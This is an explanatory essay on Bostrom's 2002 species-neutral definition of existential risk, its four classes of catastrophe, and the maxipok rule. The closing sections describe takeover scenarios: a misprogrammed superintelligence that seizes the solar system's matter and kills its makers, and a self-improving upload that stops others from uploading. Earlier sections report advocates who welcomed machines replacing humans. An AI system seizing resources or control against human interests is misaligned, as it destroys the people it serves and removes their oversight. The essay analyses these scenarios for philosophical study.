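# Species-neutral definitions of existential risk, and why a flawed successor counts as a catastrophe

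## Why a definition of catastrophe had to say who must survive

An existential catastrophe is an event that would ruin the whole future, with no later chance to recover, and an existential risk is the danger of such an event. *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that gave the term its place in philosophy, defines it in terms of intelligent life that originated on Earth and does not mention the human species. This is wider than the danger of human extinction, which is what most people who meet the term take it to mean. Bostrom's definition is species-neutral, meaning that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, and the survival of the species would not guarantee that one had been avoided.

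Suppose that five hundred years from now no humans are alive, but a civilization still covers the Earth and has spread to other planets. Its members are machines that humans once built, or descendants of humans who have altered their bodies and brains so much that no biologist would class them as the same species. If catastrophe is defined as human extinction, then one has happened, whatever else is true. But most people would want to know more before judging. It matters whether the machines killed the humans or the humans chose to turn into the successors over several generations, and it matters a good deal whether anyone in the new civilization is conscious.

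The idea that machines might take over is older than computers. According to the New Statesman (2023), the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold the real supremacy over the world. Butler's fictional Erewhonians destroy most of their machines. In the 1980s, some of the people who built machines began to recommend that machines take over.

### The welcome for machine successors

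The best known of them was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the history of life as a history of information. For about three billion years, the instructions for building organisms were stored in DNA and improved only by blind trial and error. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn, and some began to pass on their discoveries by example and eventually by language. A growing share of human knowledge is now stored outside the body, in libraries and computers. On this view, humans are the current carriers of a culture that can continue without human biology once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves. In passages from the book reproduced on organism.earth, Moravec calls this a new "genetic takeover", in which human DNA is no longer needed.

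Moravec also estimated when this would happen. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one, which makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. At the rate computing was getting cheaper, a supercomputer would reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate is rough, since it relies on a compromise between two numbers a hundredfold apart, but it put machines with human abilities within the lifetimes of many of his readers.

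In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile for the magazine *Wired*, Moravec predicted that robots would do every job better than people by about 2040. Humans would live on taxes from fully automated companies, which would move some of their research into space, where energy and raw materials are cheap. Eventually one of these companies would fail, leaving its machines in space with nobody in charge. The machines would compete, grow more intelligent and in the end want the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not expect humanity to last long after that. But he rejected Platt's description of this as our demise, because he saw the robots as a continuation of humanity and their replacing us as no more an extinction than the arrival of a new generation of children. One might object that children do not usually take the planet from their parents, even in a "swift and painless" takeover.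 Platt also reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

This thinking mixes the hope that machines will replace humans and flourish with the hope that humans will become the machines. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) left it to the reader's point of view whether humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He had personal reasons for preferring the transformation. In *After Life* he admits that it would be disappointing to spend eons listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, because he wanted to join in. The line between the two hopes is hard to draw, since it is unclear at what point a person changed gradually into a machine would stop being human. Moravec had noticed this at school, where he asked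 a classmate to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work.

Transhumanists want people to use technology to develop beyond the human condition. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a hostile essay in The New Atlantis, describes *Mind Children* as perhaps the movement's founding text. It also quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who wrote in *Beyond Humanity* that a better organism would crowd humans out, and that this would end humanity only as a biological form of life. Marvin Minsky took similar ideas to the readers of *Scientific American* in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He was one of the founders of AI research, so this was hardly a fringe view within the field. Advocates attributed people's revulsion at these ideas to "species chauvinism", according to a 1999 Los Angeles Times article, *Are Computers on a Pathway to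 Replace the Human Species?*

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. The British statistician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine. By 1998, according to the New Statesman, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. In Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy traced his alarm to the day he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and heard him say that humans would become robots or fuse with them.

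Some people still hold this hope. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) relays a researcher's account of a recent dinner in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

### John Leslie on replacement by computers

Philosophers had written little about the end of humanity when John Leslie, a professor at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* in 1996. The book surveys the ways humanity might die out. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, reproduces the list, which includes nuclear war, asteroids, an unwillingness to rear children, a new big bang in a laboratory and "disasters connected with computers". Leslie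 gave humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving another five centuries.

Leslie (1996) was gloomier in *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article that appeared a month before the book. He put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40 per cent, up from a first guess of 5, because of the doomsday argument, which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If the species dies out soon, people alive today have an ordinary place in its history, but if it goes on to fill the galaxy, they are among the very first humans, which would be surprising. According to the argument, early extinction is therefore likelier than it looked, though this reasoning remains highly controversial.

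Transhumanists read the book. On the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for the movement, a correspondent suggested that much longer lives and fewer births would make the argument harmless. Bostrom replied in August 1998, in a message headed *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, that one could count moments of experience instead of people, and the argument would then apply again.

Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, lists the complete replacement of humans by computers among the threats. He reports that several AI researchers think this might be a good thing, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter, and that at least one expert has announced he is working towards it. Leslie opposes replacement and suspects that the researchers' view rests on bad philosophy. He finds it far from clear that a computer, however smart, would ever be truly conscious,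 and a thing without consciousness cannot have a life worth living.

That objection does not depend on species. If computers turned out to be conscious and to live well, complete replacement would still be human extinction, but Leslie's reason for dreading it would be gone. In the article's next sentence, he partly shifts from human extinction to a broader concern, attacking ethical theories on which the extinction of "all intelligent life" would be no tragedy. The two events are different if anything else intelligent exists.

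### What "human extinction" got wrong

For readers who shared Moravec's hopes, "human extinction" poorly described what to avoid. Imagine a population whose members replace failing organs with better artificial ones, then parts of their brains, and finally move their minds into computers. Nobody dies, and their friendships, languages and unfinished work carry over. Yet *Homo sapiens* is now as extinct as if an asteroid had killed everyone. A transhumanist would say that this was the goal, but anyone whose sole aim was to prevent human extinction would have to prevent it.

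Someone could object that the copies in the computers may not be the people who went in, or may not be conscious at all, and that something terrible would then have happened. But that objection is about minds and lives, as Leslie's questions were, rather than how many members of a species survive.

A definition based only on the survival of the human species also makes the opposite mistake of missing catastrophes that humans survive. Bostrom describes a fundamentalist movement, religious or ecological, that comes to dominate the world when surveillance or mind control can protect its rule against any revolt. He mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar example. Under such a government, humans might survive in large numbers and good health for as long as the planet lasts, but they could never change how they live or reach the better futures once open to them.

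The case at the start of this section shows a further gap. If the last human has gone and the civilization of machines or altered descendants then destroys itself, a definition limited to human extinction does not cover this second event, although transhumanists consider it the real disaster. A definition that suited them therefore had to name what must survive. It also had to say more than that, because the tyranny shows that survival alone is not enough.

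### Bostrom's talk and its vocabulary

Bostrom belonged to this audience. He had helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he presented an early version of his paper in Palo Alto in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered readers a "beefed-up version" and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, originally the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published the paper in 2002. In it, Bostrom thanks Leslie and Joy and cites Moravec's books on machine intelligence.

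The notice describes existential risks as ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed, so the idea that a future can be lost while people go on living was there early. Bostrom later replaced "humankind" in the definition with the broader phrase about intelligent life from Earth. This does not show that he changed his mind, since he uses the two loosely side by side in the finished text.

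The paper also uses the term "superintelligence", which its first readers already knew, to mean a mind, most likely a machine, that far exceeds human beings in intellectual ability. Bostrom was concerned with superintelligence chiefly because that ability could bring great power. A superintelligence might invent new technologies quickly and, if its goals were hostile or mistaken, overrule everyone else. He still thought it desirable to develop superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other dangers, including those from nanotechnology.

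An upload is a mind that has moved from a brain to a computer, where a program carries out the computations that neurons used to perform, so it is no longer a biological human. In Moravec's version, as Platt relates it, a robot surgeon works down through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating each layer in a machine, until the skull is empty. Bostrom writes that the process, if it succeeds, preserves the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. The claim about consciousness is contested, and Leslie's doubt about conscious computers applies directly to it.

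Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities than ours. He describes them as beings that "we might one day be able to become", which sounds like the transhumanist hope that humans will transform themselves and leaves out Moravec's robot heirs. But a footnote in the paper implies that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence would be a form of posthumanity, so the word seems to cover successors that were never human.

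Finally, a singleton is a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. Bostrom's examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he stresses that many different groups and individuals could live within either. He thought a singleton might be needed because rival societies may be unable to protect the things they value from competition with each other. The unshakeable tyranny described above would also be a singleton.

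## The 2002 definition and its four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In the paper, which came out in March 2002 while he was at Yale, Bostrom works up to his definition from ordinary misfortunes. He measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Setting probability aside, he divides scope into three levels and intensity into two, which makes six kinds of risk. He gives examples of five:

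| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

An endurable risk may do terrible damage, but people can recover from it or find ways to live with it. A terminal risk either kills people or permanently leaves them with far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom counts life in prison as terminal for the prisoner and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people, though neither need kill anyone. A tyranny that no revolt can overthrow would have much the same effect on the whole world.

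The cell marked X contains the risks Bostrom calls existential, which are both global and terminal. The cell next to it includes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either, even though many individuals, and perhaps whole peoples, would not. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but he did not consider it an existential risk.

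Bostrom's probabilities are subjective: they depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because as far as anyone knew then, there was some chance of it. An existential risk can therefore disappear because somebody does a calculation, even if nothing else changes.

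Bostrom gives several reasons for treating these risks separately. People learned to deal with earthquakes, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Preventing one benefits everybody on Earth, whoever pays for it, so markets will probably supply too little prevention. The harm is even larger if the welfare of future generations counts.

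Ageing seems to belong in the grid's cell marked X because it is global and terminal, yet humanity carries on. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this problem prompted Bostrom to add a level of scope by 2008, "transgenerational", for events that affect all later generations. Torres objects that the new level measures time while the others measure space. An inherited mutation, for example, may affect only one person at a given moment but many people over the centuries. Torres would define an existential catastrophe as global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity. This is tidier, although the word "permanently" in the 2002 definition already covers most of what the time requirement adds.

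### The wording

Bostrom calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Almost every word of this definition has caused some difficulty, but Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, call it perhaps the most canonical definition of the term and date the field from Bostrom's paper.

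Intelligent life will presumably end at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), concludes that the catastrophe is premature extinction. Bostrom's 2002 wording doesn't specify that annihilation must be premature, though later in the paper he makes an exception for the end of the universe.

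Greaves also explains why a definition should refer to life that originated on Earth instead of life on Earth. Where people live has no moral importance in itself, so if they all moved to other planets and did well there, an empty Earth would be no catastrophe. A thriving alien civilization elsewhere also shouldn't make up for the loss of everyone who came from here. But the phrase also covers intelligent species not descended from humans that might evolve on Earth millions of years after humanity died out. For this reason *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the organization Convergence Analysis, refers to "humanity or its 'descendants'" instead.

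It is also unclear what counts as intelligent. Torres imagines a volcanic winter that kills every human but spares the chimpanzees, who are surely intelligent to some degree. One could reply that this hardly matters, because a planet left to chimpanzees would have lost nearly all its potential, and the second half of the definition would apply. A civilization of machines that think but feel nothing raises a similar problem. Bostrom requires intelligence and does not mention consciousness (Greaves adds the word "sentient" to her version), so the machines would presumably count as survivors. Anyone who finds their future worthless, as Leslie would, has to give the same reply and say that the potential has been lost.

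Much therefore depends on "potential", which Bostrom does not define. Torres suggests that for a transhumanist it involves becoming posthuman and ever-increasing productivity and knowledge. An anarcho-primitivist might think life will reach its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering, and others would measure progress by happiness instead of output. Torres doubts that any fact could settle the dispute.

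Bostrom's idea of potential must include things that the people concerned would never miss. He counts a world like that of *Brave New World* as an existential catastrophe, even though its rulers condition people from before birth to want the lives they get and so frustrate hardly any of their aspirations. The grid's description of a terminal risk, as one that would stop its victims living as they aspire to live, therefore only partly explains what he means by potential.

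"Permanently" excludes any disaster that is followed by a recovery, however late. Torres finds this too strict, because civilization could lie in ruins for a billion years and then revive, and this would not count as an existential catastrophe. One answer is that the billion years could not be recovered, and losing them might itself be a drastic loss of potential. Bostrom sets no threshold for "drastically". He describes the classes with phrases such as "extremely narrow" and "minuscule", which suggest that nearly everything must be lost, but it is unclear whether he would have counted a permanent loss of half.

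### Is the definition really species-neutral?

Although the definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, Bostrom writes in the next sentence that an existential risk is one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled", and the paper's subtitle is about human extinction scenarios. Torres treats the two statements as competing definitions. People can apply the one about humankind without first agreeing about values, because whether a species has died out is a matter of fact. But it has the problem with "human extinction" described earlier, which Torres calls the problem of good extinction. A happy change into another species would count as a catastrophe.

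Other passages in the paper support both species-neutral and human-centred readings. When he explains the grid, Bostrom says that a global risk affects humankind "(and our successors)", and he plainly thinks that humans turning into something else could go very well. Yet he defines posthumanity as what "we" might one day become, and a whimper as the loss of things that "we" value. Bangs are supposed to be extinctions of all Earth-originating intelligent life, but his list of them includes a superintelligence that kills humankind and would presumably still be running afterwards.

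The most natural reading is that "humankind" loosely means humans and whatever they turn into. On that reading, the species can disappear without a catastrophe, but it is less clear whether a successor that people built, rather than became, would belong to the group whose potential matters. Bostrom's 2002 wording allowed the species to be left out of the definition, but he did not argue openly for this until 2013.

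### The four classes

Bostrom took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, in which the world ends with a whimper, and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Beard and Torres point out that earlier writers on extinction worried mostly about the process of dying out and the lives lost, whereas Bostrom sorts catastrophes by outcome.

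A bang is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, by accident or by design. Bostrom lists eleven possible causes, roughly from most to least probable in his view. The first is that somebody deliberately releases microscopic self-replicating robots, which could eat or poison the biosphere. He expected such a weapon to be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. The next four are nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which everyone may be living, a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered virus. Accidents with self-replicating robots are sixth, "something unforeseen" is seventh, and experiments in high-energy physics are eighth.

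Natural dangers are near the bottom of the list, with disease ninth and an asteroid or comet tenth, just above runaway global warming. An object more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and it would probably need to be three to ten kilometres across to kill all humans. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Nanotechnology may be prominent partly because his first audience was at the Foresight Institute.

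In a crunch, human life continues in some form but never develops into posthumanity. Civilization might collapse, and the survivors might find that the easily reached coal, oil and minerals had already been used up. A world government might stop technological progress, or societies might settle into arrangements that prevent it, as many have for long periods in the past. The technology needed to become posthuman might also prove too difficult to develop. Bostrom also considered whether talented people might have too few children to sustain an advanced civilization, but he noted that IQ scores had been rising and that natural selection is too slow to matter here. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

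In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but in a form that covers only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable. In all of Bostrom's examples, someone or something takes control of the posthuman world: a selfish upload, a superintelligence with the wrong goals, or an intolerant world government that permits very few of the good things such a world could contain. A handful of people could form such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, and whether the result was a shriek would depend on their values. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability.

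In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but then develops in a direction that leads, slowly but irrevocably, to the loss of almost everything valuable. In the evolutionary version, uploads and machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so those that devote all their resources to growth soon outnumber those that use some for play or other unprofitable pursuits. Unless a singleton prevents this, perhaps by taxing those that pursue only growth, the future may belong to beings that do nothing people now value and may not be conscious.

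The other whimper Bostrom discusses is conquest by aliens, which he was content to leave to future generations. He took the evolutionary danger more seriously. It might take a very long time to unfold, but the competition may be impossible to stop once it has started, so decisions made quite soon could determine the outcome.

### Sorting a future into its class

Bostrom gives no procedure for deciding which class a future belongs to, but his definitions amount to a series of questions:

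1. Does intelligent life from Earth come to a sudden end? If it does, this is a bang.
2. If not, does it ever reach posthumanity? If it never does, this is a crunch.
3. If it does, is posthumanity extremely narrow from the start? If so, this is a shriek.
4. If not, does its value drain away later, with most of its potential still unrealized? If so, this is a whimper. If not, there has been no existential catastrophe.

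Here is how six futures come out:

| Future | Sudden end? | Posthumanity? | Narrow from the start? | Value drains away? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | – | – | – | Bang |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | No | No | – | – | Crunch |
| A world government halts technology for good | No | No | – | – | Crunch |
| A repressive regime rules a posthuman world for good | No | Yes | Yes | – | Shriek |
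| Aliens conquer a flourishing posthuman civilization | No | Yes | No | Yes | Whimper |
| Posthumans use up the resources of the universe after a full history | No | Yes | No | No | No catastrophe |

The class a disaster falls into depends heavily on its timing. A repressive world government causes a crunch if it takes power before posthumanity and a shriek if it takes power afterwards, even if its ideology and methods are the same. Bostrom counts alien conquest as a whimper only because he imagines it happening to a civilization so widely spread that the aliens would need a long time to conquer it. If aliens arrived next year and quickly killed everyone, that would be a bang.

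Everybody also dies in the last future, but Bostrom says it would be misleading to call this an existential risk, because such an ending may be the best anyone can hope for and humanity would have realized a good part of its potential first. An outcome is a catastrophe because of how far it falls short of what could have happened.

The four classes do not cover every existential catastrophe. If people had fewer and fewer children until the last person died thousands of years from now, the extinction would be too gradual to be a bang, and it would not be a crunch because human life continues in a crunch. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the candidates for bangs that he rejected as too unlikely. It would clearly be an existential catastrophe under the main definition, which does not require suddenness.

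### Staying human as a catastrophe

Readers are often surprised that a crunch can be a world in which people are happy and free. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended and animals suffer very little. The essay says that, by ordinary moral intuition, this future would have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. But if these people and their descendants remained biologically much like humans today, with similar minds and lifespans, for as long as the Earth was habitable, their world would be a crunch under Bostrom's definitions. It would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would an asteroid impact that caused human extinction.

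Bostrom writes that, because of how he defines existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology there would be no chance of avoiding one. He uses this to defend technology, though he also considers it the source of the greatest dangers. The defence will not persuade anyone who doubts that posthumanity is worth having, since it rests on the definition and would hold however dangerous technology turned out to be.

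Beard and Torres identify two moral views that might lead someone to accept such a definition, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so more happy lives are always better. They cite Bostrom's 2003 estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ biological humans per century, or about 10³⁸ simulated minds if people converted whole planets into computers.

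The figure for simulated minds is 10¹⁵ times the figure for biological ones. If a simulated life is as good as a biological one and what matters is the total, then a humanity that settled the entire supercluster but stayed biological would still have given up all but a million-billionth of its potential, which is certainly a drastic loss. But both assumptions are controversial, and anyone who rejects either has much less reason to regard staying human as a disaster.

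### What is desirable?

Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In one possible posthuman world, everyone belongs to the same religion and spends a very long and blissful life in worship, with no possibility of leaving. A believer might think this world realizes everything worth having, while a transhumanist would probably call it a shriek, even if they agreed about every fact. Bostrom's own example is a regime based on "mistaken religious or ethical convictions", but calling them mistaken already assumes a view of what is desirable.

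He replies that some futures would be shrieks under most reasonable views of what is desirable. This is plausible for a universe that exists to please one selfish mind, but many futures would be harder to judge. For instance, he mentions that if it is very desirable for people now alive to become posthuman themselves, even a long delay would be a shriek.

Even classifying an event as a bang depends on a value judgement, as Bostrom notes when discussing the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop reproducing. In Greek myth, Silenus tells King Midas that it is better not to exist, and Schopenhauer argued for the same conclusion. Bostrom says that if they were right, humanity's voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. His definition of bangs therefore implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If that assumption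 is correct, it would be an existential catastrophe for people to kill themselves because they had wrongly come to reject it, though Bostrom thought this extremely unlikely.

There are also less exotic reasons to doubt that early extinction would be very bad. Greaves notes that this is unclear on theories that judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Those who care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness are also less likely to think it bad. Others believe the world would be better off without humans, because humans do so much harm to animals. Greaves expects people with these views to still want a term for the worst disasters, since many of them would agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover was one. They could keep a concept of existential catastrophe that excludes bangs.

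### The estimate of 25 per cent

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, in his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He explained that one way to estimate the chance of success is to assign a probability to each disaster, add these up and subtract the total from one. But he gave only rough rankings, not these probabilities, so there is no calculation to check.

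Bostrom also considers indirect evidence, most of which is hard to interpret. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations, which suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that visibly spreads through space is extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, the outlook is bad. But it may well be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, so he concludes that we can infer little from this about the chances of becoming posthuman. Humanity's survival so far doesn't reassure him either, because even if intelligent life almost never got this far, anyone asking the question would have to be living on a planet where it did.

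Bostrom's figure has no time limit, so it is hard to compare with Leslie's, which was for human extinction within five centuries. It also covers all four classes, so it is not an estimate of the chance that humans will die out. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human would exclude some of the crunches, but this would change the figure little because Bostrom thought crunches unlikely. Disagreement about shrieks could change it much more. Bostrom wrote that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1 per cent.

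### Maxipok

From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. By this definition, a future in which a world war kills a billion people is okay if civilization recovers and goes on to realize its potential, while the common-sense utopia is not okay if its inhabitants never become posthuman.

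Bostrom contrasts the rule with maximin, under which people choose the action with the best worst case. He points out that nobody can rule out extinction, because a bubble of collapsing space from a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth at any moment. Every action's worst case therefore includes extinction, so the best choice under maximin is the action that brings the most benefit before the end.

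*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which maxipok leads to the wrong choice because it ignores how good an okay future is. In the example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would make civilization permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and therefore permanently 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the government because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

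Let the future be worth 100 without the government if everyone survives, and nothing if they do not. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 100, or 99. With the government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. The essay divides the effect of any action on expected value into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if none occurs. The subscript 1 stands for taking the action and 0 for doing nothing useful. In the example, the higher chance of survival adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value, and the lower quality of the future changes it by 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government therefore lowers expected value by 4 overall, but someone who follows maxipok considers only the gain of 1.

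The rule would be safe if the change in quality were always small. This would be true if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and there were no way to move them in between. According to the essay, Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. The essay gives reasons to doubt this. A dictator who lived forever could make society almost as good or as bad as he pleased. Groups with different ideals might also divide up space, and the value of the whole would then depend on how much each group held.

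How much the example weakens Bostrom's case depends on how seriously he meant the rule. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that the real target must be the stronger claim that practically everyone trying to do good impartially should follow it. The 2002 paper supports the objection, since Bostrom calls maxipok "a prima facie suggestion" there and says that there are clearly other moral objectives. A year later he wrote, less cautiously, that for utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

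## Two flawed successors: the badly programmed superintelligence and the transcending upload

In two of the futures Bostrom describes, a mind far more capable than any human ends up controlling the world. One is a machine whose makers gave it the wrong goals, and the other is a former human who has been uploaded to a computer. He counts both futures as existential disasters, even though intelligence from Earth survives in them, perhaps for billions of years.

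Bostrom writes that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellect gives it the power to do so. In his example, somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He describes the mistake as treating a subgoal, which an agent pursues only as a means, as a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. A mathematician may want a proof badly, but she would give it up if it endangered her family, whereas the machine in the example has no goal besides solving the problem.

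Bostrom refers his readers to a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build a benevolent superintelligence. In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time. The idea may be older, as *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, suggests that it came from Marvin Minsky in slightly different words.

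A machine built to solve a mathematical problem might use a whole solar system for computing power. Yudkowsky explains that more computing power helps with many different supergoals, so machines with very different aims would all have a reason to acquire it. Converting the last planet might improve the machine's chances of solving the problem only very slightly, but a machine that values nothing else has no reason to leave the planet alone.

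Yudkowsky thought that competent designers could avoid this. He saw two ways for it to happen. First, a well-meaning machine might not look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill people. Simple checks would help, such as making the machine think much harder about any plan that affects a large mass of matter. He also expected that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice the people living in it, and that milder mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first. Second, programmers might make the proof the machine's only supergoal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" because it meant leaving out their reasons for wanting a proof, including the need for somebody to report it to.

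He worried more about a subtler form of this mistake. People who fear losing control of a machine often want to make some rule absolute, so they make it one of the machine's supergoals, even though they value it only as a means. The machine is then given the rule but not its purpose, so it cannot tell when following the rule would defeat that purpose.

### Why the machine is on two lists

Bostrom lists the badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs and again among the shrieks, where he says in a single sentence that it takes over and carries out the faulty goals people gave it by mistake. He does not explain why it is on both lists.

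A bang requires more than the death of all humans, and a shriek can happen without any human survivors. People on Earth built the calculator, and it is intelligent enough to take planets apart. If it counts as Earth-originating intelligent life, such life continues after the last human has died.

Calling this a bang could be defended in two ways. One is that a machine may not be alive, though Bostrom includes machine intelligences among the inhabitants of a posthuman world. The other is that the calculator might not last. Yudkowsky considers a machine whose only goal, once achieved, cannot be undone by any later event, which might be true of finding a proof. After succeeding, it would have no reason to prefer any action to any other, so it might fall idle, continue with some leftover subgoal or behave at random. If it fell idle for good, intelligent life from Earth would have ended, a little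 later than humans did. Bostrom gives neither defence, and he was probably using "humankind" loosely, as he does elsewhere in the paper.

The best evidence of how Bostrom would sort such cases is the paper's eleventh footnote, at the end of the list of crunches. It concerns a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this "could count as a whimper". To count as one, he writes, the machine would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity; otherwise the outcome would be a shriek.

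The word "whimper" is odd here because these humans never become posthuman. Their world fits the definition of a crunch, so Bostrom probably meant "crunch". But both the journal's version and the copy on his website have "whimper", even though the website copy corrects other errors, such as the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Whichever word he intended, it is hard to imagine a machine that can rebuild the solar system but is too limited to count as posthumanity. By the footnote's reasoning, then, the calculator is a shriek, even though everybody is dead:

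| What the machine does | It is too limited to be posthumanity | It is a form of posthumanity |
|---|---|---|
| Kills all humans | Bang, unless the machine counts as intelligent life | Shriek |
| Holds humans back for ever | Crunch | Shriek |

The word "unless" in the table obscures a gap in the classification. Suppose a machine that counts as intelligent life but falls short of posthumanity kills everybody and never develops any further. This would be an existential catastrophe, but it would belong to none of the four classes. It would not be a bang, because intelligent life survives, or a crunch, because human life does not. Nor would it be a shriek or a whimper, because both require posthumanity.

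The calculator counts as an existential catastrophe whichever class it belongs to, since a solar system devoted to one calculation has lost nearly all its potential. But the class matters for estimating the total risk, because adding up the probabilities of the different disasters, as Bostrom suggests, works only if they do not overlap. Someone who gave the flawed superintelligence a 10 per cent chance and counted it under both bangs and shrieks would overstate the total by 10 percentage points. Bostrom's 2013 classification removes the overlap.

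### The transcending upload

In Bostrom's upload scenario, scientists learn to move human minds into computers before anyone has built a machine with human-level intelligence. The first uploads think much as they did before, but they are far easier to improve than brains. Engineers can give them faster or additional hardware, or streamline their design. An upload running a thousand times as fast as a brain would get through a year's thinking in about nine hours.

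An upload could use some of that time to work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version would be better at finding the next improvement. If this process is sudden, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays about as intelligent as before. It could then quickly invent new technologies and use them to prevent anyone else from uploading.

From then on, the posthuman world may reflect the preferences of one egoist. In the worst case, Bostrom writes, such a world would be "worse than worthless", presumably because it would contain more suffering than good. But even an egoist who hurt nobody and filled the galaxy with statues of himself would prevent almost everything that others might have done with it.

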